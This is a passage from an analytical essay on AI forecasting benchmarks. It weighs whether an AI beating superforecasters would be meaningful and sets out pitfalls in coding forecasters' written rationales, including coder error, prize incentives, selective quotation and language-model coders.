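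- The superforecaster score comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for how hard those are.
- Many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement does.
- The institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck.

A rough calculation shows how much the last reason could matter. Suppose a system as good as the superforecasters has a 50% chance of beating their score in one round, and a weaker system has a 2% chance. The stronger system is 25 times as likely to win a single round. Over a year of 26 rounds, it is almost certain to win at least once, but the weaker system has a 41% chance of doing so (1 − 0.98²⁶), so the likelihood ratio for at least one win is only about 2.4. The ratio would be higher if the same systems tend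 to fail on the same questions, because repeated tries would then add less. Still, the forecaster who raised this point had good reason to expect an early date and to learn little from it.

The institute has a reasonable defence. Just before calling the superforecasters bullish, it wrote that "the significance of that achievement is debated", and it explains the debate in the full report. "Bullish" described the dates they forecast, and their median date was the earliest. A summary has to leave out most reasons, and Good Judgment could quote these because the institute had published them. Good Judgment also calls the benchmark a serious research project and the institute transparent about its methods.

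Both sides are right, one about when AI would beat the benchmark and the other about what that would mean. The superforecasters expected a win sooner than the other groups did, and at least some of them thought it would be weak evidence of better judgement. The post gave three numbers for the timing and half a sentence on the significance, so a journalist in a hurry would probably have reported only the numbers. The institute could have avoided this by adding a line about what superforecasters thought a win would show.

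Good Judgment's own claim about "many respondents" also needs a count. It has a commercial interest in the answer, and the reasons it quotes don't all point the same way. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, which is a reason for a late date and suggests that a win would mean a great deal. Coding could test the claim. Suppose researchers sorted 60 superforecasters like this:

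| | Doubts that the test measures the ability | Gives no such doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to win by 2028 | 24 | 8 |
| Expects it later | 7 | 21 |

If three quarters of the forecasters who gave early dates were doubters, compared with a quarter of those who gave late dates, Good Judgment would be right. If about a third of each group were doubters, the early dates would need another explanation. These numbers are invented, but the institute could get the real ones from the rationales it has.

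People also disagree about which way the comparison is unfair. A later post, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, complained that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone, although experiments show that teams do better. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark favours people by comparing one model with the median of a whole crowd. Both comments would get the code "doubts that the test measures the ability", but a good codebook would split them, because the first implies that a model's win would mean less than it seems and the second implies that it would mean more.

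### Where coding goes wrong

A forecaster may choose a number first and look for reasons afterwards. Someone who answers 20% by instinct can then remember the two-year rule and write it down, and a coder will record it as the cause of her forecast. Researchers could test for this by telling a random half of the panel that the rule doesn't apply. If people who cite the rule rely on it, their forecasts should rise when they are told this.

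Rewards can also change what people write. In the second survey, the institute offered ten prizes of $200 and told panellists they were likely to win by naming an important barrier to the use of AI that others rarely mentioned. The prizes help collect ideas but make counts of them unreliable, because a panellist who hopes to win may leave out the obvious reason that everyone shares.

High agreement between coders doesn't make a codebook valid. Two coders can agree that a rationale mentions the olympiad and still be wrong to treat this as a sign of confidence in AI, since people with low forecasts mentioned it too. Coding errors also distort how common a doubt appears and make real differences look smaller. Suppose a coder catches 80% of the doubts about a test but also sees a doubt in 10% of the rationales that contain none. If 5% of the rationales contain a doubt, the coder will report 13.5%.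 In the invented ForecastBench table, 75% and 25% would become 62.5% and 27.5%, shrinking the gap from 50 percentage points to 35.

Quotations are easier to cherry-pick than counts. The institute printed three rationales from people with high forecasts on the Millennium Prize question and five from people with low ones, and Good Judgment printed the ones that supported its case. Readers remember a vivid sentence, such as one expert's remark that the rapid scenario was "unhinged", without knowing whether two people thought so or a hundred. Quoting a random sample of rationales next to the counts would help.

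Language models make this work faster. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 113 hours just to read 1.7 million words, and proper coding takes two people. A model could do it in an afternoon. But two runs of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so a high kappa between them is weak evidence that the coding is correct. Researchers would still have to code a few hundred rationales by hand and compare the model's codes with their own. Panellists can use language models too. If fifty of them ask the same chatbot to write up their reasons, a coder will find the same argument in all fifty rationales, even though few of the panellists had thought of it.

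The Riemann proof offers a better test of forecasters' stated reasons than any measure of agreement. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that by June 2026 the panel had reached its eighth survey and had begun to repeat old questions. The institute has said that it wants to see how views on the Millennium Prize change. It could group the experts who gave low forecasts for 2027 by the reasons they wrote in 2025. Those who said that AI lacked the necessary creativity should now raise their forecasts sharply, unless they have since learned of the two-year rule, while those who cited the rule should hardly move. If both groups moved by the same amount, those reasons probably had little to do with their forecasts.
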